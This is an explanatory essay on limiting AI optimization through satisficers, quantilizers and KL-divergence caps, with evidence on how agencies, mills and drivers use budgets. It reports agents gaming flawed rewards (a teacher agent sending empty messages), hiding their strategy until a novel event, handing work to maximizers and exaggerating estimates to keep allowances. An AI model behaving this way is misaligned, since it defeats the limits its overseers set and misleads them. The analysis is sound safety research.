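Armstrong proposes a way to build this agent in *Creating a satisficer* (2015). A designer AI wants u to be high and another quantity, v, to be low, but doesn't know what v is. It proposes a satisficer, which a second AI can veto. The second AI wants v to be high and cares only slightly about u. The designer won't propose anything it expects to raise v, and the second AI will veto anything that lowers v by more than a little. Because v could be almost anything, the safest proposal is an agent that reaches an easy target for u and otherwise changes as little as possible. Armstrong wants the satisficer to "do the easy evident thing" instead of optimizing the universe to be sure it has succeeded.

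Critics in the comments found two problems. One is that the scheme discourages large benefits to others as well as large harms. In their example, a mail robot might give up one delivery to save one pedestrian from a truck, but not to save two. The other is that a simpler formula might do the same work, namely to choose the policy that maximizes

E[u] − (E[v] − v₀)²,

where v₀ is the expected value of v if the agent does nothing. This is a charge for deviation, and it grows with the square of the change. Armstrong called his scheme an initial idea and agreed that he wasn't sure how it would behave under uncertainty. If the simpler formula does work as well, the attempt to define "enough" has led back to charging for impact, with the measurement problems that charges have.

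SatisfIA answers the stability objection by writing the decision rule by hand and keeping it fixed, so that training cannot turn the agent into a maximizer. This excludes agents that consist of a single trained network, and current AI agents mostly learn how to decide through training. The project's researchers also concede that an agent with a fixed rule could get another agent to maximize on its behalf. Preventing that would require a further rule against causing others to maximize, which they consider beyond the project's scope.

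All these designs aim for what Arbital calls *mild optimization*, in which an AI paints one car pink and then stops because it isn't trying that hard. Yudkowsky would give the AI a small, achievable goal and a penalty on impact, and have it pursue both mildly so that it doesn't go to extremes to bring its measured impact down to zero. He finds the quantilizer the most promising candidate in terms of stability. It picks at random among the better plans and, unlike a satisficer, isn't indifferent to replacing itself with a maximizer.

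## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, introduced the *quantilizer* in 2015 and published a paper on it in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, meaning the probabilities with which a trusted source, such as a competent human, would choose each possible plan. The designer sets a fraction q, and the agent then does the following:

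1. It ranks the plans by expected reward.
2. It keeps the best plans, working down from the top, until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q. It discards the rest.
3. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in the same proportions as in the base distribution.

If q is 1, the agent imitates the trusted source. As q approaches zero, the agent becomes a maximizer that considers only plans the source might choose. In its announcement of Taylor's paper, MIRI describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

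Suppose trusted employees have often done the job in the five-departure example. They followed the plan exactly in 40 percent of runs, took only A in 30 percent, A and B in 20 percent, A, B and C in 8 percent, and A, B, C and D in 2 percent. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the last two options, which make up 10 percent of the runs. It takes A, B and C in every run and adds D in one run out of five.

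| q | Average units used | Average minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 49.6 |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 82.6 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 105.3 |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 115.8 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 119 |

Under a cap of 10 units, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 leaves 2.4 units unused on average. It does so because the employees seldom took D, not because it has any reason to save units. If the employees had taken D in most runs, the quantilizer would use all 10 units every time.

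### The limit on expected harm

When a quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution, it has to scale up the remaining probabilities by 1/q to make them add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let γ(a) be the base probability of plan a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then

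Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

The expected harm from the quantilizer is at most 1/q times that from the trusted source. This factor is 10 when q is 10 percent and 100 when q is 1 percent. The main attraction of the design is that nobody has to know which plans are harmful or how to measure harm.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which does 100 points of harm while the others do none. Choosing from the base distribution does 0.1 points of harm on average, so with q = 1 percent the bound is 10 points. The quantilizer keeps the ten plans with the highest reward. If the harmful plan is among them, it picks that plan one time in ten, and the expected harm is 10 points, equal to the bound. Otherwise, the expected harm is zero. A maximizer would do 100 points of harm in every run if the harmful plan ranked first.

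The bound is on an average, so one run in ten can still do the full 100 points of harm. The bound is also low only if the base's average harm is low. In the earlier example of 100 possible departures, the ten that save the most time each do 6 points of harm, and the average over all 100 is 1.5. A quantilizer choosing one departure with q = 0.1 would always pick one of those ten. Its expected harm of 6 is well within the bound of 15 but no lower than a maximizer's.

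A comment in *explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler method that is almost as good: drawing N plans from the base distribution and taking the best. A plan can be chosen only if it is drawn, so this method makes it at most N times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The best of 100 draws therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1 percent. On average, it beats 99.0 percent of the base distribution, compared with 99.5 percent for the quantilizer. Matching a quantilizer with a tiny q takes a great many draws. In a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, an advocate of risk-averse AIs says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

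### A quantilizer uses its whole allowance

The 1/q limit is itself a kind of allowance, and we can derive how much of it the agent uses. Suppose a designer lets a maximizer choose any probabilities P(a), provided that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. The maximizer's problem is to

maximize Σ P(a) u(a) subject to P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every plan a,

where u(a) is the expected reward of plan a. The solution is to raise the probability of the best plan to its limit, then do the same for the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the plans so far have a combined base probability of q, which is where a quantilizer stops. The maximizer's solution *is* the quantilizer.

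So a quantilizer is a maximizer with an allowance in an unusual unit, and it uses all of it in every task. In the example of 1,000 plans, each of the top ten becomes exactly 100 times as likely, even if the plan in 500th place would do the job perfectly well. (When the cutoff falls in the middle of a plan's probability, that one plan stays below its limit.)

A standard way to express how far one distribution is from another is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

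KL(P‖γ) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/γ(a)).

Here every plan the agent might choose has a ratio P(a)/γ(a) of 100, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whatever the task. No distribution that keeps this ratio at or below 100 for every plan can have a higher divergence.

The derivation agrees with a result of Taylor's, restated in the LessWrong post *when to use quantilization*, that quantilizing earns the most reward of any strategy that keeps the largest ratio within a given limit. Another of Taylor's results explains why a designer would want to limit that ratio. Suppose an agent makes one plan 200 times as likely as the base does. If all the hidden harm is in that plan, the agent does 200 times as much harm as the base. A designer who doesn't know where the harm is can guarantee only that the agent does no more harm than the base's harm multiplied by the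 largest ratio. Carey (2019) points out in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that there is no such limit for a plan the base would never choose.

An agent can therefore still use up its allowance under quantilization. But quantilization changes the unit of the allowance, so using all of it can cause only a limited multiple of the harm people already accept from the trusted source.

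A reward that levels off can leave some of this allowance unused. Suppose every option that saves at least 90 minutes earns the same reward, and 30 percent of the employees' runs reached that level. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses among these options in proportion to their base probabilities, each becomes only 3.3 times as likely, and the agent averages 5.2 units of deviation instead of 7.6. But this depends on how the designer handles ties. Carey's definition lets the agent order tied options arbitrarily, so it could still pick a third of them and make each 10 times as likely.

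### Several steps in a row

An agent that quantilizes each step of a task separately can deviate much further from the base distribution than one that quantilizes whole plans. With q = 0.1 at each of three steps, a sequence of actions can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with at most 10 times as likely if the agent quantilizes the whole plan with q = 0.1.

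For example, suppose a plan has three steps with ten equally likely options each, which makes 1,000 equally likely plans. Only the plan that takes the highest-scoring option at every step is harmful, and it does 100 points of harm. An agent that quantilizes each step by keeping the best tenth of the options is left with only the top one, so it always carries out the harmful plan, as a maximizer would. An agent that ranks whole plans and keeps the best tenth chooses at random among 100 of them, so its expected harm is at most 1 point.

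Quantilizing the steps separately is less of a problem if the harm done at each step doesn't depend on what happens at the others. The harm at each step is then at most 10 times the base's, and so is the total. The danger is that steps can be harmful in combination. For example, a migration agent might turn off the backups at one step and delete an old database at another. Trusted employees do each of these things fairly often, but almost never both in the same job.

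To keep the overall factor at 10 over three steps, the designer would have to set q to 0.46 at each step. Over 50 tool calls, q would have to be 0.955, so the agent could rule out only the worst 4.5 percent of its options at each call. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly. Quantilizing whole plans avoids the problem, but the agent must then choose a plan before it starts, and that plan must cover how to respond to surprises.

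### Capping the divergence

Developers already keep language models close to a base distribution. After training a model to predict text, they train it further with a reward and usually penalize it for moving away from an earlier version of itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a penalty on KL divergence as the most popular safeguard against learning too much from a flawed reward, and one that most implementations use as of 2026.

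The penalty is a charge per nat. If the charge is β, the best policy is

P(a) ∝ γ(a) × exp(u(a)/β),

which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. The policy takes the base distribution and tilts it toward plans with a high reward, more steeply when the charge is low.

Capping the divergence gives the same formula, with β now the Lagrange multiplier on the cap. When the cap binds, β takes the value that makes the divergence equal to the cap. A maximizer under a KL cap therefore uses all of it, as it does with other binding caps on an average. It leaves some unused only if it can choose the best plan every time without reaching the cap. If that plan has a base probability of one in 1,000, choosing it every time requires a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

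A KL cap of 4.6 nats allows the same divergence as a quantilizer with q = 1 percent, but an agent under the cap can concentrate that divergence on far fewer plans. Suppose one plan earns 1 point and all others earn nothing. The table shows how often each agent picks that plan.

| Base probability of the plan | Quantilizer with q = 1 percent | Maximizer with a KL cap of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 percent | 100 percent |
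| 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent | 75 percent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 percent | 38 percent |

If the plan in the second row does 100 points of harm, the expected harm is 10 points with the quantilizer and 75 with the KL cap. The KL cap allows more harm because KL divergence is an average of logarithms. Making a plan 380,000 times as likely, as in the last row, adds only ln 380,000, or 12.8 nats, in the runs where the agent picks it, and the other 62 percent of runs lower the average.

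Trained models also tend to concentrate on a few options. *ARMOR* (2026) describes experiments that penalized a mathematics model for moving away from its best version so far. It attributes the failure of ordinary penalties to their "mode-seeking nature", meaning that the model can keep a few answers the earlier version already favored and drop the others. A much higher penalty discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

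KL caps do have one advantage over caps on a simpler measure, total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that a maximizer with a cap on total variation makes an action more likely only if an unrestricted maximizer might take it. Such a maximizer can even take actions that the base policy never would, which a KL cap rules out.

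### When the base is only a prediction of people

Cohen and colleagues mainly argue that a language model agent can stay close to its base distribution without staying close to what people would actually write, because the base is usually a model that predicts human writing.

In a simple case, people never delete a certain file, but the training data doesn't rule it out, so the predictor gives deletion a probability of 1 percent. An agent that matches the predictor deletes the file in 1 percent of runs. Its KL divergence from the predictor is zero, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite. Training the predictor on human data keeps KL(people‖predictor) small, but the agent's safety depends on KL(agent‖people).

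Their main theorem is about an idealized predictor that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any such hypothesis, there is another under which people behave identically until some event E happens and then start to maximize the agent's reward. If E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The second program is a little longer because it must also describe E, the reward and the level of reward to aim for. If that description takes 20 extra bits, the predictor must give at least 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, of its weight to hypotheses of the second kind. After E, an agent can collect almost the maximum reward with a divergence of no more than 20 bits (13.9 nats).

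More data hardly helps. The simplest event that has never happened becomes harder to describe as the predictor sees more of the world, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also note that an agent with a cap on its lifetime divergence can imitate the base until something new happens, then use all the divergence it has saved to switch to its own strategy. For most of its life, such an agent would look as restrained as the executor that saved its one unit of allowance for a better opportunity.

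Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and earned more reward the more positive a separate rating model judged the student's replies to be. Mixtral played the student and also supplied the teacher's base distribution. A fixed KL penalty per token (a word or part of a word) stopped restraining the agent once it had found a strategy with a high enough reward, and with a higher penalty the agent never learned anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a hard KL cap of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation into the agent's network.

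With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to send empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of the divergence on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral predicted more empty messages, so the agent needed very little further divergence to continue. With 10 nats, the agent used almost all of its budget on the same strategy, with moderate success. The judge, GPT-3.5, preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89 percent.

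A cap of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people collect for training. They conclude that the agent, though within 10 nats of the model that predicts people, was probably more than 10 nats away from real people.

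They also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the cap, which halved the divergence available per token. The 20-nat agent then gave empty answers even more often, and the 10-nat agent about as often as before. A switch to silence needs most of its divergence only once, so a low average per token doesn't prevent it in a long conversation. They advise developers to consider total divergence instead.

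The experiment is stronger evidence of how an agent uses its allowance than of a drive to use all of it. At the start of training, the network's target was to use a sixteenth of its remaining budget on each token. An agent that met this target would use more than 90 percent of the budget within 40 tokens, even if it had learned nothing about rewards. Training determined which behavior the budget went toward, and the result was a teacher who ignores an unhappy student. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem concerns an unrealistic predictor and that present systems are too weak to confirm it directly. The silent teacher does show an agent adopting a simple behavior that is unlikely but possible under the base.

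Their remedy is a more pessimistic base, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of human behavior gives it. If the true model is among them, any agent within 10 nats of this base is also within 10 nats of the people. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to build this at a practical scale.

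Later work puts the pessimism in the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty. The penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model, which can overrate unfamiliar answers. With a reward model built to avoid overrating them, the agent did better without the penalty, which had excluded good policies far from the base. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study an agent that believes rewards could be hugely negative, although they actually lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it avoids novel schemes because they risk a large loss.

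### Choosing the base and q

A quantilizer also needs a safe base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long article on the theory of AI agents, raises the question of where one would come from. Human behavior is the obvious candidate, but people make mistakes. If ten of the 1,000 plans are harmful instead of one, and those ten have the highest reward, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent picks a harmful plan every time.

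The guarantee also assumes the reward leaves out only harms, or at most limited benefits. Many ordinary human actions may have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could then multiply the bad effects without keeping the good ones. Carey proves that if the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the possible harm is limited but the possible benefit isn't, the best guarantee comes from imitation or full maximization, not from anything in between.

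Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and move ahead. In another, a car in a valley earned reward for being far to the right, although the aim was to drive to the finish line. The third was a pinball game in which players can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts per task.

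The quantilizers did better than the reward maximizer on all three tasks, but they beat plain imitation only on the hopping task. There, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, while those with larger q did about the same. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. A quantilizer that learns from a few hundred examples only approximates an exact one, so the results don't contradict the theory, but they give little reason to expect large gains from quantilization in practice.

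To choose q, designers need to know how much hidden harm the trusted source causes on average, but they rarely have that number. If the harm is equivalent to losing k minutes, the time a quantilizer saves after accounting for hidden harm is, on average, at least its average apparent saving minus k/q minutes. The next table applies this bound to the employees' runs.

| q | Guaranteed net saving if k = 1 minute | Guaranteed net saving if k = 5 minutes |
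|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6 | 44.6 |
| 0.6 | 81.0 | 74.3 |
| 0.3 | 101.9 | 88.6 |
| 0.1 | 105.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.02 | 69.0 | −131.0 |

The best choice is 0.1 if k is 1 minute and 0.3 if k is 5 minutes. But k is the harm nobody has recorded, so the supervisor can only guess its value. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which analyzes a related design, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

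The visible results always improve as q gets smaller. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.02 saves the supervisor 3 more minutes per run. It also weakens the guarantee, but that doesn't appear in any log. *Embedded Agency* compares the level of acceptable risk to a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

Sources also differ on whether a quantilizer would hand its work to a maximizer, as a satisficer might. MIRI suggests that it would avoid doing so if such delegation would be very unusual under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds another agent. Both can be right, because the answer depends on the base distribution. If trusted people would build a maximizer once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 1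 percent does so at most once in 10,000. But if the employees routinely use a planning program to find the best schedule within 10 units, the quantilizer will probably use it too, and the program will return A, B, C and D.

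## What organizations do with budgets and tolerances

The executors in the calculations above are idealized. Researchers have also measured how government agencies, factories and drivers use the room their limits leave them. Agencies with expiring budgets behave much like the reward maximizer. Factories and most drivers leave a large part of their allowance unused, partly for reasons that wouldn't apply to an artificial executor.

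### Budgets that expire

US federal agencies must commit most of their discretionary money, the part that Congress grants year by year, before the fiscal year ends on September 30. Whatever they haven't committed by then goes back to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, model an agency with a budget B for two six-month periods. Spending x in a period has a value of α·v(x). The function v rises with x but more and more slowly, and α is a random number that measures how useful spending is in that period. A flu outbreak, for example, could raise it. The agency learns each α only when the period begins, and after seeing the first one it chooses its spending to

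maximize α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)] subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B.

In Liebman and Mahoney's model, an agency always spends its whole budget because more spending always has some value to it and returned money has none. Congress values the spending the same way the agency does, but also counts what each dollar costs society. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last dollar spent provides less value than it costs society.

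Suppose the budget is $100 million, each dollar costs society $1, and α is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Suppose the last dollar spent in a period is worth 50α/x dollars, where x is the period's spending in millions. In the first half of the year, the agency spends until the last dollar is worth as much as it expects a dollar to be worth in the second half. It therefore spends $33.3 million if α is low and $60 million if α is high, or $46.7 million on average. This leaves an average of $53.3 million for the second half.

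If α is low in both halves, the agency spends $66.7 million in the second half, and the last dollar it spends is worth 38 cents. An agency that counted the cost of money would have spent $25 million in each half and returned $50 million. Congress would itself choose a budget of $100 million, because the last dollar is worth exactly $1 on average over all the cases, so the waste doesn't come from an oversized budget.

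### The last week of September

Liebman and Mahoney tested the model on 14.6 million federal procurement contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion in total. Procurement is only about 15 percent of federal spending, but it is the part agencies can time most easily. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7 percent of the money, 4.9 times the average of the other weeks. Even spending would have put 1.9 percent in that week, and every major agency spent at least 3.6 percent.

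The rush was largest for things an agency can buy at almost any time, such as building repairs, office furniture and information technology (IT). It hardly affected fuel, since agencies may not use this year's money to buy next year's gasoline. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that he got a phone call at 9 p.m. every September 30, when the fiscal year had just ended on the East Coast. The caller wanted to know whether he could use any money in his remaining three hours. Recorded spending on contracts under $100,000 in the Pacific time zone rises by 75 percent on the last day.

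A rush isn't necessarily wasteful, because an agency can prepare good projects in advance in case money is left over. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at 686 major IT projects with a total planned cost of $130 billion. Each project's rating, from 0 to 10, combined its costs, its schedule and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating, depending on the controls used. Weighted by cost, 48.7 percent of last-week projects scored below 4, compared with 8.6 percent of the others. Without weighting, the figures were 10.6 and 5.7 percent, so a few very large, low-scoring projects account for much of the weighted gap.

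Agencies may save their least useful projects for the end, or their contracting staff may do worse work in the rush. Competitive contracts more often attracted only a single bid, which is a sign of haste. Liebman and Mahoney can't tell how much each cause contributes, but they test some rival explanations. If the gap arose because the least competent officials finished last, comparing projects from the same contracting office should shrink it, and it doesn't. The gap comes entirely from the information officers' evaluations. These officers might be prejudiced against projects they remember as rushed, but those who had joined the agency recently gave last-week projects similarly low marks.

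These results confirm that agencies save early and spend late, and that the late spending is worse. They don't directly test the prediction that matters most for deviation allowances, that agencies have nothing left at the end, because contract records include the money agencies committed but not the money they returned.

### Money the Justice Department may keep

Since 1992, the Justice Department has been allowed to move unspent money, up to 4 percent of its annual revenue, into a fund for IT and similar projects and use it for up to five years. This kind of rule, called carry-over, removes one of the model's two conditions, because unspent money now has value to the department. The table gives the share of contract spending that fell in the last week of the year.

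| | IT | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 3.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Other agencies | 12.1 percent | 8.5 percent |

At other agencies, the share for IT was 3.6 percentage points higher than for everything else, but at the Justice Department it was 5.9 points lower. Liebman and Mahoney take the difference between these two gaps, 9.5 points, as the effect of carry-over. This assumes that the department's IT spending would otherwise have followed the same pattern as elsewhere. The department could not carry over money for its other spending, which did show the usual rush.

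The evidence on quality is much weaker. Only 15 of the rated projects belonged to the Justice Department, and only one of those began in the last week. That project had the highest rating of the 15, and the difference from other agencies is statistically significant, but Liebman and Mahoney caution against relying on a single project.

Carry-over also works only if Congress leaves the saved money alone. If Congress cut the next budget by a dollar for every dollar saved, the agency would gain nothing by saving and would spend everything. Even if it could keep half of its savings, it would still prefer some purchases that are worth less than they cost. The Justice Department, which carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006, had some reason to worry about such cuts. In 2008 Senator Tom Coburn complained that it was keeping billions it didn't need instead of returning them to taxpayers.

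Liebman and Mahoney fitted a longer version of their model to the procurement figures to estimate the effect of carry-over. They estimated that Congress could allow carry-over, cut an agency's budget by 13 percent, and still get the same value from the spending. Letting agencies use leftover money for four more months would achieve 90 percent of the gain from unlimited carry-over, and one more month would achieve 41 percent. The rush wouldn't just move to the new deadline, because the agency would already have its next budget to cover emergencies and could take its time with the old money. These estimates come from simulations that assume officials don't need a deadline to finish projects.

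### The ratchet

An agency may have another reason to spend its whole budget. If Congress takes unspent money as a sign that the agency didn't need it, the next budget will be smaller, and the agency will be worse off than if it had spent the money. Economists call this a *ratchet effect*.

Liebman and Mahoney mention the ratchet as a possible additional incentive, but they don't measure it, and their model produces the rush without it. The best evidence for the ratchet is what officials say. Fichtner and Michel (2016), in *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending*, cite a report by Missouri's state auditor, who found that various state agencies spent more than a quarter of their general revenue money in the last two months of the year, compared with the sixth they would have spent at a steady rate. Employees told the auditor they feared that unspent funds would lead to budget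 cuts.

Fred Thompson, a public finance scholar at Willamette University, calls the idea that fear of cuts drives this spending an urban legend. He argues that legislators pass the next budget well before the current year's books close, so they can't yet know what an agency will leave unspent. Fichtner and Michel answer that Congress rarely finishes the budget before the new fiscal year starts. According to Liebman and Mahoney, it never finished on time between 2000 and 2009. Thompson's timing argument is therefore weak for the federal government. But agencies' fear of cuts doesn't prove that cuts follow, and Fichtner and Michel acknowledge that there is little evidence about the motive.

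Differences between departments also suggest that the type of spending affects its timing, whatever the motive. In September 2015, the State Department committed 34.9 percent of its contract money for the year, while the Energy Department committed 5.7 percent, less than the 8.3 percent that even monthly spending would give. Both had the same deadline and answered to the same Congress. The Energy Department pays contractors to run large laboratories, which probably leaves it less freedom to choose when to spend.

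### Plants that stay far below their permits

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, found that large pulp and paper mills in the United States discharged far less than their water pollution permits allowed, even though treating waste is expensive. They studied 251 mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004. On average, the mills discharged less than 40 percent of the permitted oxygen-depleting waste and about 30 percent of the permitted solids. In a typical month, only about 1 percent of them broke a limit.

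A margin for error explains part of this slack. Mills treat waste with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature, acidity and other conditions, so a mill can't fully control how much it discharges. Mills that usually polluted less than half of what they were allowed still accounted for about half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste. The executor left a similar margin when it planned to use 7.67 units under a cap of 10, because it couldn't predict its own deviation exactly.

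The mills' response to fines supports this explanation. In the year after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state, including those far below their limits, reduced their discharges of oxygen-depleting waste by about 6 percent and of solids by about 8 percent. For oxygen-depleting waste, the reduction was larger at mills that were more likely to break the limit by accident. The risk of a fine influenced even mills whose average discharges might suggest that the limits didn't matter to them.

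Solids fit this pattern less well. A mill's cuts in solids depended more on its risk of exceeding the limit on oxygen-depleting waste than on its risk of exceeding the limit on solids. The same treatment removes both, so a mill worried about one limit ends up with slack in the other. Likewise, an executor with separate limits on money and on files changed could leave most of its money unspent because it had reached its limit on files.

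Shimshack and Ward explain why discharges vary with enforcement, but they don't try to explain why discharges are so low in general. In *Over-compliance in Point Source Water Pollution*, Horowitz (2001) examined whether plants stay below their limits only to leave a margin for error. Most of the plants in that study treated wastewater. Their usual limit was 30 milligrams of oxygen-depleting waste per liter, and they often averaged around 6. Among 764 plants that had made no major changes, those with more variable discharges polluted less, as the margin-for-error explanation predicts. But Horowitz estimates that even with perfectly predictable discharges, plants would use only about 60 percent of what their permits allowed. Using similar monthly records, Bandyopadhyay also concludes in *Do Plants Overcomply with Water Pollution Regulations?* that plants stay further below their limits than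 a margin for error requires.

Horowitz attributes the rest mainly to pressure from local communities, and perhaps to managers who can't tell how careful they are because the readings vary so much. The evidence for community pressure is suggestive at best. Bandyopadhyay found that plants in richer communities were less likely to break their limits, but Horowitz notes that the effects of income and other local characteristics are large but imprecisely measured. Between 10 and 25 percent of the plants had no slack, and some of those seriously exceeded their limits.

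Some of the slack also seems to depend on monitoring. Chakraborti (2020) studied 264 municipal plants in Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia. Where monitoring of the surrounding water had dropped by 70 percent, plants increased their discharges of oxygen-depleting waste by 18 to 39 percent relative to the others.

Horowitz expects that plants would use far more of their allowance if they could trade it. A plant could then aim for exactly its permitted level, selling unused permits after a good month and buying some after a bad one. If bad months hit different plants at different times, the plants could average 100 percent of their limits without a penalty. Trading would in effect replace the cap on each plant with one cap on their total, which makes the full allowance easier to use, as a cap on an executor's average does. Horowitz predicts a similar effect from enforcing limits yearly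 instead of monthly. Both are predictions rather than observed results, and both follow from the part of the slack that plants leave as a margin for error.

### Drivers and the tolerated excess

Speed limits are a closer parallel to an approved plan with a deviation allowance, because the limit states what drivers should do and the police tolerate some excess. On September 1, 2007, the Finnish authorities lowered the speed cameras' tolerance from about 20 km/h to 4 km/h on a 43-kilometer stretch of two-lane rural road with 13 cameras, and they told the public about the change.

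Luoma, Rajamäki and Malmivuo (2012), in *Effects of reduced threshold of automated speed enforcement on speed and safety*, compared speeds before and after the threshold reduction with speeds on a control road. Average speed fell by 2.5 km/h, and the share of vehicles over the limit fell by 11.8 percentage points. Kallberg (2010), in *What can Estonia learn from the Finnish Experience*, describes the same drop as a halving, which implies that the share fell from roughly 24 percent to 12 percent.

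About three quarters of drivers were therefore using none of the tolerance when it was 20 km/h. If everyone had driven as fast as the cameras allowed, cutting the tolerance by 16 km/h would have lowered the average speed by 16 km/h instead of 2.5. Some drivers did slow down when the tolerance shrank, and they slowed down between cameras too. Kallberg reports that average speed over a 6.5-kilometer section fell by 3.3 to 3.6 km/h, more than at the cameras.

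The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the lower threshold from that of the publicity, and drivers may not have known how much the cameras tolerated before. Traffic and bends in the road also keep some people below the limit whatever the police do. Even so, most people follow the limit and a minority exploits the tolerance, whereas a maximizer that cared only about arriving sooner would treat the limit plus 20 km/h as the real limit.

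### What carries over to an artificial executor

The rush to spend before a deadline isn't specific to officials. An executor rewarded only for minutes saved meets both conditions of Liebman and Mahoney's model if it can always find another departure that saves a little time and its allowance lapses at the end of the task. Uncertainty about later opportunities affects only how soon the executor uses the allowance, as in the three-step calculation.

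Agencies' late spending is of lower quality for reasons that apply only partly to software. Like an agency, an executor with allowance left near the end becomes less selective, but it has no contracting staff to overwork. Haste would be a problem mainly if a person had to approve the departures and many arrived at once.

The ratchet also requires that someone set later allowances according to past use and that the executor value those later allowances. Suppose a supervisor caps each task at the number of units used on the previous one. The current cap is 10, but only departures A and B are available on this task, and together they use 4 units. An executor rewarded for this task alone takes both and stops. On the next task all five departures are available, but the cap is now 4, so the executor saves 100 minutes instead of 119.

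An executor rewarded for both tasks together would do better to use up the other 6 units now, even on departures that don't help the current task. It would even accept departures that set the current task back by 18 minutes, because keeping the cap at 10 gains it 19 minutes on the next one. The ratchet can therefore make an executor take departures that damage the task, while the deadline alone only makes it take ones that are barely worth taking.

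An executor may waste allowance even if it doesn't consider later tasks. Suppose caps are based on past use, and developers test several executors on a long series of tasks and keep the one that saves the most time. Executors that use only what they need end up with smaller caps and lower scores, so the developers are more likely to keep one that happens to waste allowance. The supervisor can avoid this waste by setting each cap according to the work ahead. But if the supervisor relies on the executor's estimate of how much one more unit would save, an executor that values later allowances has a reason to exaggerate.

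An artificial agent may keep a margin for error, as the mills do, but it has no neighbors to placate and doesn't feel uneasy at high speed. A designer would have to build an equivalent reason for restraint into its reward, or training would have to instill one. Language models learn from text written by people, including drivers who obey speed limits that nobody enforces and officials who spend leftover funds on furniture at the end of the fiscal year, so a trained agent could have learned either to hold back or to use up what it is allowed.

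## What trained AI agents do with the budgets they are given

Programs that learn under an explicit cap can end up using almost all of it if the training method is good enough. The language model agents in recent tests received their budgets only after training and mostly ignored them. Some left most of the budget unused, and others kept using it when more effort could no longer help.

### Agents trained against a cap

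In the navigation experiment of Fan and colleagues, a simulated robot earns reward for reaching goals, subject to a cap on its safety costs. With their method for removing slack, the robot's costs finished near the cap. With two rival methods, CRPO and ESPO, costs settled well below the cap and the robot earned less reward. CRPO switches between raising reward and lowering cost, depending on whether the policy satisfies the cap. ESPO balances the two aims in a single update. Neither has a mechanism for pushing an overly cautious policy back toward the cap.

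The robots trained with CRPO and ESPO therefore left part of the cap unused, although using it could have earned them more reward. The training method caused this, since all three robots had the same task and cap. Fan and colleagues tested only this one task and don't claim that the methods would rank the same way on other tasks.

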